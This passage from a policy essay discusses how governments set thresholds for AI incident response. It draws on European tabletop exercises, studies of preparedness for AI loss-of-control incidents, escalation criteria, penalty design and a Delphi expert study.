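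Officials want thresholds, though. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model because they had no independent way to assess it. A better map would not have given them either the thresholds or an independent assessment.

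The same gap exists for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities could lead to such an incident or which warning signs are best. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed some. A team that wants to turn a map into a threshold would also have to propose criteria and then test them on past incidents, as a companion paper did.

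The choice of penalty depends on the link in the table's sample row. A map can show that heavier penalties might reduce reporting, but someone has to measure the effect before a legislature can choose an amount. The closest evidence so far comes from other fields, such as Kesari's study of data breach laws.

A map can show the causes behind a risk estimate, but the numbers have to come from experts or data. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts explained their scores and could read each other's reasons. One expert changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading the comments and concluding that companies cutting corners on safety could cause severe harm. Readers can examine that argument as well as the scores, although both are one person's judgement.

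After a serious incident, a government may have to set a threshold before any of this evidence exists. It can still use a map to look for side effects, as long as it presents the threshold as a provisional judgement and sets a date to reconsider it. For example, a regulator could require reports of all AI incidents that put someone in hospital, count the reports and near misses for a year, and use those figures to decide whether to change the threshold.
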